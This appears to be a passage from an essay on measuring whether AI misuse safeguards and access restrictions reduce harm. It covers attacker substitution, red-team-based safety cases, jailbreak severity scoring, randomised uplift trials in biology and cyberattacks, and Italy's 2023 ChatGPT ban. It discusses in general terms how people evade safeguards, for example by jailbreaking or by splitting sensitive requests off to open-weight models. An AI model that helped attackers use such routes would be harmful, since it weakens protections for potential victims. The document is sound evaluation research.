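Two of the three prevented attacks would have come from attackers who stop. Attackers who switch tools make half of all attempts, but the restriction prevents only one of their attacks, because their new tool is nearly as good as the restricted model. This 2-point difference is the restricted model's uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than with the best alternative.

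If the other tool succeeds 16% of the time, those 50 attempts produce 8 successful attacks instead of 4, and the total rises to 11. The safeguard then makes things worse, although its test result is the same. The break-even point is a 14% success rate for the other tool.

Attackers might ignore a better tool until a safeguard pushes them to it, either because they don't know about it or because the restricted model is more convenient. Hugging Face's staff, who were defending rather than attacking, ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines only after commercial models had refused their requests.

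The example also holds the number of attempts at 100, but a cheaper tool lets attackers try more often. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) reports that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at advertised prices. The same budget would therefore buy about two and a half times as many tasks with GLM-5.2. If the attackers who switch only doubled their attempts, from 50 to 100 at 8%, the total would again be 11.

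The hardest numbers to find are the shares of people who respond to a restriction by stopping, switching services or evading the restriction. Researchers have measured some of these shares among ordinary users of blocked services, but attackers may behave differently.

### When a new policy changes behaviour

Even good measurements of those shares may not help predict the effect of the next restriction. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the common practice of forecasting a policy's effects by assuming that relationships in past data would still hold after the policy changed. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, is that they may not, because people take the policy into account when they decide how to act. For example, unemployment seemed to be lower in the past when inflation was higher. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to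 expect higher prices and adjust wages accordingly, and the jobs might not appear.

The attackers in the example split 20, 50 and 30 in response to a particular safeguard. Suppose the developer then closes the main way around it, and the success rate of evasion drops from 10% to 2%. If the split stayed the same, there would be 50 × 8% + 30 × 2% = 4.6 successful attacks a week, down from 7. But the evaders would now do better with the other tool, which has an 8% success rate. If 20 of the 30 switch to it, the total is 70 × 8% + 10 × 2% = 5.8. The reduction is then 1.2 successful attacks a week, half of the 2.4 calculated with the old split.

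Test results carry over to a new policy more easily than the share of attackers who take each route, because test results don't depend on what attackers expect. Predicting those shares requires an explanation of why attackers choose one route over another, which may depend, for example, on how much time they are willing to spend.

### A safety case that starts from red-team effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) links test results to real-world harm through a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer wants to show this for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

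The developer begins with a red-team test. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to the harm, and red-teamers try to get them answered. The developer records how much time each red-teamer spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they get answered in that time, rather than a single success rate. Constant account bans would disrupt the exercise, so red-teamers keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the service's identity checks.

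The next step turns time into a chance of causing harm. Let *U*(*t*) be a novice's chance of success after *t* days with an unguarded assistant, and *G*(*t*) the chance with a guarded one. Without safeguards, the novice makes *Q* requests a day. Evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, which Clymer and colleagues treat as uncertain but which can be a single number here. Then

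*G*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*)

With safeguards, the same answers give the same chance of success but take longer to get. If 100 answers give a novice a 10% chance and the novice can make five requests a day, getting them from an unguarded assistant takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60. Assuming evasion time rises in proportion to the number of answers, a novice who gives up after 45 days gets only 75 answers and has the same chance as someone who used the unguarded assistant for 15 days.

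The result therefore depends on how long people persist. Experts estimate the distribution of that time, *f*(*t*), along with the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage from each success, *D*. The yearly risk is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *G*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where the integral is the average chance of success across people who give up at different times. The developer does the same calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts. With 200 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, an average chance of 1% without the assistant means $2 million of expected damage. If the chance is 3% with the guarded assistant, expected damage is $6 million, so the assistant adds $4 million. An unguarded assistant that raised the chance to 8% would add $14 million.

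This method partly answers the Lucas critique, because the share of people who run out of patience and stop rises with the strength of the safeguard instead of staying fixed. It still needs assumptions about behaviour. Clymer and colleagues list six and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk, but this is harder than it sounds.

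The calculation uses the same number of attempts per year with and without the assistant. But a capable assistant might attract people who would never have tried without it. If it raises the number of attempts from 200 to 300, there are nine successes a year with the guarded assistant and two without it. The assistant then adds $7 million of damage, rather than the $4 million calculated with 200 attempts in both cases. Using 300 attempts in both cases gives only $6 million, so it is less cautious than it looks. It includes 100 attempts that nobody would have made without the assistant. The developer would need a separate number of attempts for each case.

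They also assume that novices send a guarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as an unguarded one. A novice who meets refusals has good reason to change the plan. Suppose the ten most sensitive of the 100 requests account for 35 of the 40 days of evasion. The novice could ask the guarded assistant the other 90 and take those ten to an open-weight model that needs five days to set up. The attempt would then take 30 days instead of 60. A red team allowed to use only the assistant under test would not find this faster route.

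The equation for *G* has a related problem when taken literally. If the safeguards are very strong, a novice who insists on using the assistant spends nearly all their time on jailbreaks and may be less likely to succeed than someone with no assistant. The assistant would then appear to prevent harm, but a real attacker would give up on it and use something else. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing the chance of success with and without the guarded assistant at each point in time, and using the higher one.

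Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This may make the estimate too high, since the prospect of being reported to the police could deter people who have plenty of time. The estimate may also be too low, because the formula uses the same *D* with and without the assistant, even though an assistant that helps an attacker choose a more vulnerable target increases the damage from each success.

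The safety case continues after release, when far more people can look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works on every request. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that can respond within one month has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. New attackers would leave the developer less time. The researchers acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to cases where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and they call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters.

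### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic applied the idea of marginal risk to individual jailbreaks in July 2026, when it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after restoring access to Fable 5. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic rates each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
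- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

The sum of the four scores determines the level. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because a jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores therefore makes sense, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Just as multiplying by zero gives zero, a jailbreak with no capability gain is scored no further and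 is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

Under that rule, the Log4Shell jailbreak, which was severe in 2021, now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The flaw is still dangerous to any organisation that never fixed it.

Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It treats finding vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find them, and as low-risk if other models or tools already can. As rival models improve, the same request can move from high-risk to low-risk, which would make a benchmark with fixed labels out of date. There is also a danger that several companies will each relax their limits because the others' models have become just as capable, as in the example of the two models with zero marginal risk.

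The scale helps a company decide which jailbreak to deal with first. It can't predict how many attacks a jailbreak will cause, because none of the four axes measures how many people want to attack or how many would switch to another tool if the company fixed the problem.

### When a restriction becomes a delay

Log4Shell became easy to find as scanners caught up. Open-weight models similarly catch up with restricted AI models, and researchers have estimated how quickly. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months.

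In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

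In the example of the 100 weekly attempts, the safeguard prevented three successful attacks a week. Suppose an open-weight model then arrives that is as capable as the restricted one and has no effective safeguards. The 50 attempts that moved to another tool now succeed 10% of the time instead of 8%, which raises the weekly total of successful attacks from 7 to 8. If the 20 attempts that had stopped also resume with the new model, the total returns to 10 and the restriction no longer prevents any attacks. In that case, the restriction would have prevented about 52 attacks if the new model arrived after four months, or about 91 if it arrived after seven. An evaluator who measured the effect in the first month and projected it over a year would report 156.

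The lag starts at the closed model's release, so a restriction that starts later has less time to work. With a four-month lag, a government that acts three months after release gains about one month. The restriction may still have some effect after that if the open model is harder to use or needs expensive hardware.

The lag for a particular danger can also differ from the average. The Decoder reported that on the Chrome vulnerabilities, where the score reflects progress towards a full exploit, the leading US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. A restriction on that ability might therefore stay effective for longer than Epoch AI's four months suggest. But the institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the test. Attackers face those safeguards in the public versions, and may already prefer a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

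The measured gap between open and proprietary models also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The size of the gap varies widely between individual models too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

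The Lucas critique applies to the lag too, because restrictions can change it. Some developers allegedly train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. A US government adviser accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks, because Anthropic's classifiers block the most dangerous answers and would have left few of them to copy. If so, the classifiers made Kimi K3 less capable of cyberattacks as well as limiting Fable. The evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot AI might simply have put less effort into cyber skills. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow from 3–6 months to nine months if measures against distillation slow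 their developers further. AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

A delay of a few months can still prevent harm after it ends. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. If they use those months to find and fix vulnerabilities, attackers who later get an equally capable open model will have fewer left to exploit. To measure this benefit of a restriction, an evaluator should count the vulnerabilities defenders fixed before the open model arrived, and estimate how many of them attackers would have exploited before they were fixed if everyone had received the closed model on the same day.

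## Randomised trials of access to AI

The calculations of how often attackers succeed with and without a model used invented success rates. A randomised trial can measure such rates for its participants. Researchers randomly choose who gets the model, then compare how well the two groups do.

Each participant has two possible outcomes, *Y*(1) with the model and *Y*(0) without it, and researchers only ever see one of them. If people could choose for themselves, those who chose the model might be more skilled or more motivated, and might have done better anyway. When a coin toss decides, the groups differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. The group without the model then shows roughly what the other group would have done without it:

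estimated access effect = average outcome with the model − average outcome without it

A randomised trial of access to AI measures the access effect. It can't measure the policy effect of a restriction, because that also depends on how many people evade the restriction, and researchers usually try to prevent evasion by locking down laptops or recording screens.

### What the comparison group may use

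Researchers call the groups in a trial arms. The tools available to the comparison arm determine which restriction the result is relevant to:

| Comparison arm has | The difference measures | Most similar restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor the internet | AI's value, including facts that a web search would have found | Loss of all online help |
| The internet but no AI | AI's value beyond ordinary research | Withdrawal of every AI model |
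| An older or weaker model | The better model's advantage | Withdrawal of the better model only |
| The same model with safeguards on | How far the safeguards hold people back | Blocking of certain requests |

The effect of withdrawing a model can depend heavily on which other models remain available. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists results from Anthropic trials that found an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. If both ratios use the same comparison group, people with Opus 4 did about one and a half times as well as people with Sonnet 4. An order that withdrew Opus 4 but left Sonnet 4 available would remove only that smaller advantage. The ratios are only descriptive, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

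*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating results in a standard form that includes the population, the task, the kind of access, the size of the effect, the counterfactual and the period. A claim that AI makes novices 2.53 times as capable, for example, leaves out most of these.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve in each task but not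 how to do it.

One arm of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 people could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm they came from. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

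Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed the whole sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help with the whole sequence.

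The individual tasks were more informative. The AI arm had a higher success rate in four of the five, most notably in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% in the internet arm. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The AI arm also completed this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

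Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because thirteen people in the AI arm and twelve in the other missed the attendance threshold, and random assignment doesn't ensure that the two groups who remained were alike. If AI kept some struggling participants from giving up, or drove some capable ones away, the groups would differ in more than their access to AI.

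After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

For a novice with a 20% chance of completing a task without AI, the estimate implies a 28% chance with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. AI might slightly lower the success rate, make no difference or double it. A fivefold improvement, which would take the novice to 100%, is very unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right. The upper part of the interval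 can apply only to the harder tasks. For example, 55.3% of people succeeded at growing cells without AI, so a perfect success rate would be only 1.81 times as high.

These figures describe beginners using mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use AI. Two fifths of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Someone better at using AI might have gained more. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researcher put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

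An increase in laboratory success also does not imply an equal increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is only a judgement, but there are good reasons to expect the smaller increase. For example, a would-be attacker needs materials and a laboratory, both of which the trial supplied.

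### Larger effects on screen than at the bench

Trials that ask for written answers have found larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. They compared people who had several AI models with people who had only the internet. They describe the group with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

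On one set of tasks, AI showed no benefit, with the AI group scoring 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suggest that it provided much of the help AI would otherwise have given. However, they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, AI's uplift depends on how good the comparison group's sources are, and it will be smaller for an attacker who already has the right paper.

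AISI, too, found a large effect on written work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol with AI as with the internet alone. This is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose participants had to carry out their plans by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do the work may teach manual skills better than reading text, which would explain the popularity of YouTube.

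AISI also commissioned a trial on cyberattacks, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and asked all of them to attempt three simulated attacks. Most of the estimated effects on completing an attack were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Much of the novices' gain came at the start, which the researchers attributed to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

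Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the AI group showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Neither study compared the same model with and without safeguards, so neither can show how much the safeguards reduced success. Measuring that would take three arms. If 10% of people succeeded without AI, 14% with a guarded model and 25% with the same model without safeguards, the model's uplift would be 15 percentage points, of which the safeguards would remove 11. A trial with only the first two arms would find an uplift of 4 points, which could reflect either strong safeguards or a weak model.

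Human trials may also miss what a beginner can achieve by handing the whole job to an AI agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans and concluded that AI capabilities now exceed the simpler settings used in earlier tests. They recommend adding active defenders, which makes a test harder and more expensive to build.

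### Forbidding AI to people who already use it

Many restrictions take AI away from people who rely on it. METR's trials with software developers come closer to this situation. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on projects they already contributed to. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one with equal probability. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, which limits the influence of differences in skill between developers.

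Before the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks on which they could use it took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. If a government had banned AI tools and asked these developers about the effect, they would have said that the ban slowed them down, even though the trial found that they worked faster without AI. Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to other settings, because the projects were large and the developers knew them well.

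METR ran a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable. More developers than in the first trial had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

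Random assignment can't correct for tasks that participants withhold from a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will find a saving of 10%. This is correct for those six tasks, but it is only a third of the average saving the developer would lose under a ban.

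Dropping tasks after assignment can bias the results even more. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 10, and AI halves the time for both. The averages are 6 hours without AI and 3 hours with it. If developers abandon every 10-hour task on which they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 2 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 50% longer even though it halves the time they take.

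This happened to some extent in the second trial, where one developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR thinks the withheld tasks and missing developers matter more. In the first trial, developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Developers who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI, so unfinished tasks don't explain the slowdown.

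METR believes that the second trial probably underestimates how much time AI saves. The same bias would affect an estimate of how much time developers would lose under a ban, because those who depend most on AI can decline to join a trial but would still be subject to a ban.

Becker and colleagues note that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, in which case part of AI's measured benefit would come from their worse performance on the tasks they do unaided. If so, the productivity of someone who has used AI for two years may fall more in the first week of a ban than it rose when they first got the tool, then partly recover as their old skills return. A trial that switches AI on and off from one task to the next wouldn't capture that recovery.

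METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It is also considering telling each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to take part. The Next Web reported that METR instead published a survey in May 2026. Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but rely on developers' own estimates, and developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

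### Correcting for people who ignore their assignment

Some participants stay in a trial but don't follow their assignment. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 analysts to two equal arms. In the arm with AI, 80 of the 100 use it, and in the arm without, 20 use it anyway. Over a month, the first arm averages 26 reports per person and the second 20. The difference of 6 is the effect of assignment, which understates the effect of using AI because many analysts would have made the same choice about using it in either arm.

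Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem of people choosing for themselves. The standard correction keeps the random groups and divides by the difference in use between them:

effect of use = effect of assignment / (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the other arm)

Here that gives 6 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 10 reports. About 20 in every 100 analysts would use AI in either arm, 20 would never use it, and 60 would follow their assignment. The first two groups produce the same number of reports in either arm, so the whole difference comes from the other 60. To raise the average for all 100 by 6, those 60 must gain an average of 10 each.

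Dividing a ban's policy effect by the share of users who obey the ban likewise gives its access effect.

Data from METR's first trial allow a rough estimate of how much using AI slowed developers, as opposed to being allowed to use it. In a sample of screen recordings, developers used AI in 83.6% of the tasks that allowed it and in 3 of the 54 tasks (5.6%) that forbade it, a difference of 78 percentage points. Dividing the 19% slowdown by 0.78 gives about 24% for tasks where use followed the assignment. The estimate is rough because the recordings cover a minority of the tasks and any use of AI, however brief, was counted.

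The correction is only valid under certain assumptions:

- Assignment affects the outcome only by changing whether people use AI. If 2 of the 6 reports in the example were lost because analysts without AI resented the ban and worked less, the true effect of use would be 4 / 0.6, or 6.7 reports. Hong and colleagues avoided one such problem by training everyone in the use of AI before assigning them to an arm. Had they trained only the AI arm, the training itself might have helped.
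- Nobody does the opposite of what they are told, for instance by using AI only because it is forbidden.
- One person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.
- The researchers know who used AI. If 30 people in the arm without AI had used it and 10 had hidden this, the answer would be 6 / 0.5 = 12 reports, not 10. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted occasional use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

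The difference in use also has to be reasonably large. If it were only 5 percentage points, dividing by it would multiply any chance error in the estimated effect of assignment by 20.

Even when all these conditions hold, the result applies only to the people who followed their assignment. The 20 analysts who would use AI regardless of assignment resemble the people most likely to evade a real restriction, and the trial can't measure what they would lose without AI.

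### When everyone is restricted at once

Participants often affect each other. For example, an analyst with AI may help a colleague who isn't allowed to use it. If AI raises output from 20 reports to 30, and colleagues without it get half the benefit through such help, they produce 25, and the trial finds an effect of 5 reports instead of 10. The usual remedy for this spillover is to assign whole teams or offices to the same arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this where people are likely to influence each other.

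Assigning groups makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. If *n* people belong to groups of size *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike members of a group are (from 0 to 1), the trial is about as precise as one that assigns this many people individually:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 1,000 employees in ten offices of 100, and a *ρ* of only 0.05, the trial is worth about 168 individuals.

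Competition causes a different error. Suppose 100 freelancers compete for 100 contracts a month, and a trial gives half of them AI. Those with AI win 60 contracts and the others win 40. The trial correctly finds that having AI gains a freelancer 0.4 contracts a month. But banning AI for everyone would not reduce the average freelancer's contracts by 0.4, because there would still be 100 contracts to share. Attackers competing for the same few vulnerable companies may be in a similar position.

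A large restriction can also create a market for evasion. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to run a service that resells access to a banned model, and customers will pay $50 a year each. The service needs 2,000 customers to break even. A trial that takes AI away from 77 people is too small to support it, but a ban that affects a million users would support it if 0.2% of them signed up. More people then evade the ban than researchers would have predicted from a small trial, including people who wouldn't have known how to get round it on their own.

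The price and quality of the alternatives can change too. A participant who loses one model in a trial can switch to a rival at its normal price. If a million people switch in the same week, the rival may raise its price or limit how much each customer can use, and the restriction would then harm users more than it harmed the trial's participants. It could harm them less if other companies cut prices to win the new customers. An evaluator can't learn from a trial which of these will happen, because a few hundred people are too few to influence what a company charges.

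Studying larger groups, such as cities, solves part of the problem. Researchers could restrict a tenth of employees in some cities and nine tenths in others, then check whether a larger share evade the restriction where more people face it. But AI companies often set one price for a whole country, and a workaround service in one city can sell to customers in another. Researchers therefore have to compare whole countries to measure these responses, and they can't randomly choose which countries ban a model. They have to use bans that governments impose for their own reasons, as Bonabi and colleagues did when they compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal.

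## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI paused ChatGPT after finding a flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to limit its processing of personal data from people in Italy. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, 2023). OpenAI blocked internet addresses in Italy on 31 March and reopened the service on 28 April, after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and letting users object to the use of their personal data in training.

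The ban is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes access for some people but not for comparable others. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that it came without warning, so people had no time to prepare. The authority also acted over privacy, not because of any effect ChatGPT had on output in Italy, and many Italians already used the tool. But Italy was not chosen at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened there without the ban.

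### Difference-in-differences

Suppose developers in Italy make 100 code contributions a day before a ban and 97 during it, while developers in nearby countries without a ban go from 80 to 84 over the same period. A before-and-after comparison for Italy would show a loss of 3, but the growth in nearby countries suggests that Italian output would have grown too without the ban.

| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
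|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 100 | 97 | −3 |
| Comparison countries | 80 | 84 | +4 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = change in Italy − change in comparison countries = −3 − 4 = −7

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the countries, such as Italy's higher starting level, and the influence of any event that affects them all equally.

The result is correct only if Italy would also have gained 4 contributions without the ban, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. The assumption can also be stated in percentages. The comparison countries grew by 5%, and the same growth would have brought Italy to 105 contributions instead of 104, which would mean the ban reduced output by 8 contributions instead of 7. Bonabi and colleagues used the percentage form.

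Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the ban, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. Bonabi and colleagues compared the gap between Italy and the other countries in each of seven earlier weeks with the gap in the last week before the ban. None of the seven differences was statistically significant. However, in the two earliest weeks Italy's relative output was 6.0% and 6.6% higher than in the last week before the ban, which is about the size of the effect they attribute to the ban. Using the average of their weekly estimates for all eight weeks before the ban as the baseline reproduces their 6.4% fall in productivity, while using only the last four weeks gives a fall of about 4%. By this rough calculation, part of the 6.4% may come from a slow decline in Italy that began before the ban.

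Only one country had the ban, so anything else that affected Italian developers that month, such as a strike or a large software conference, would look like an effect of the ban. Adding more developers can't solve this problem, because such events affect all Italian developers at once. The studies of developers leave this uncertainty out of their standard errors, which they calculate as if each developer were a separate case.

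### Synthetic control

Synthetic control uses data to help choose the comparison countries, so the researcher's own choice matters less. It builds a weighted mix of unaffected countries that matches the affected country before the event. Suppose that before the ban, an index of VPN searches stands at 26 in Italy, 20 in country A and 40 in country B. A mix of 70% A and 30% B also gives 26. During the ban, A rises to 22 and B to 42, so the mix rises to 28. If Italy rises to 48, the estimated effect is 48 − 28 = 20. A match on a single day could be a coincidence, so researchers choose weights that make the mix follow the affected country over a longer period before the event.

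*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses a variant of this method to study how Italians tried to get round the ban. It predicts searches and internet traffic in Italy using a statistical model fitted to other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, searches for VPNs were 52 points above the prediction, on an index from 0 to 100 that doesn't measure the share of all searches. The increase faded over the next three days, either because people had found a workaround or had stopped looking.

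Searches show only interest, so the researchers also looked at use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians connecting through Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the network, rose by about 9% over the week, while the number using ordinary entry points barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges to avoid detection by ChatGPT, but a bridge hides Tor from the user's own network, and the website can still recognise the connection as coming from Tor. Bridges would mainly help someone whose employer blocks Tor. The rise is therefore weak evidence that people reached ChatGPT this way, and it can't show how many did.

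### Three studies of the same developers' website

Much of the research on the ban uses GitHub, the code-sharing site, because it publicly records the time of every contribution to an open project. Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first results while the ban was still in force. They replaced them with a larger study, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. Its results differ both from their earlier ones and from those of Bonabi and colleagues:

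| Study | Developers | Compared with | Outcome | Period of the ban | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | Daily chance of publishing a release | First two working days | Down by half among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | Daily chance of producing anything | First four working days | No significant change overall, a rise among newer users |
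| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Weekly number of contributions | All four weeks | Down 6.4% |

All three sets of results come from manuscripts, not from peer-reviewed journal articles.

### Half as many releases

The abstract of the 2023 paper reports that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50%, but this figure covers only releases, which are versions of a program that are ready for other people to install. On an average day, 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. In Italy, this share fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to Austria and France, which is half of the 2.4% average.

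The study included just under a thousand such Italian users, so about a dozen fewer people a day published a release. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths. The same users' total activity didn't change significantly, and neither did any outcome for users who listed no organisation. The fall in releases was the only significant result among the paper's 16 main estimates. If the ban had no effect and the estimates were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 would be significant at the 5% level.

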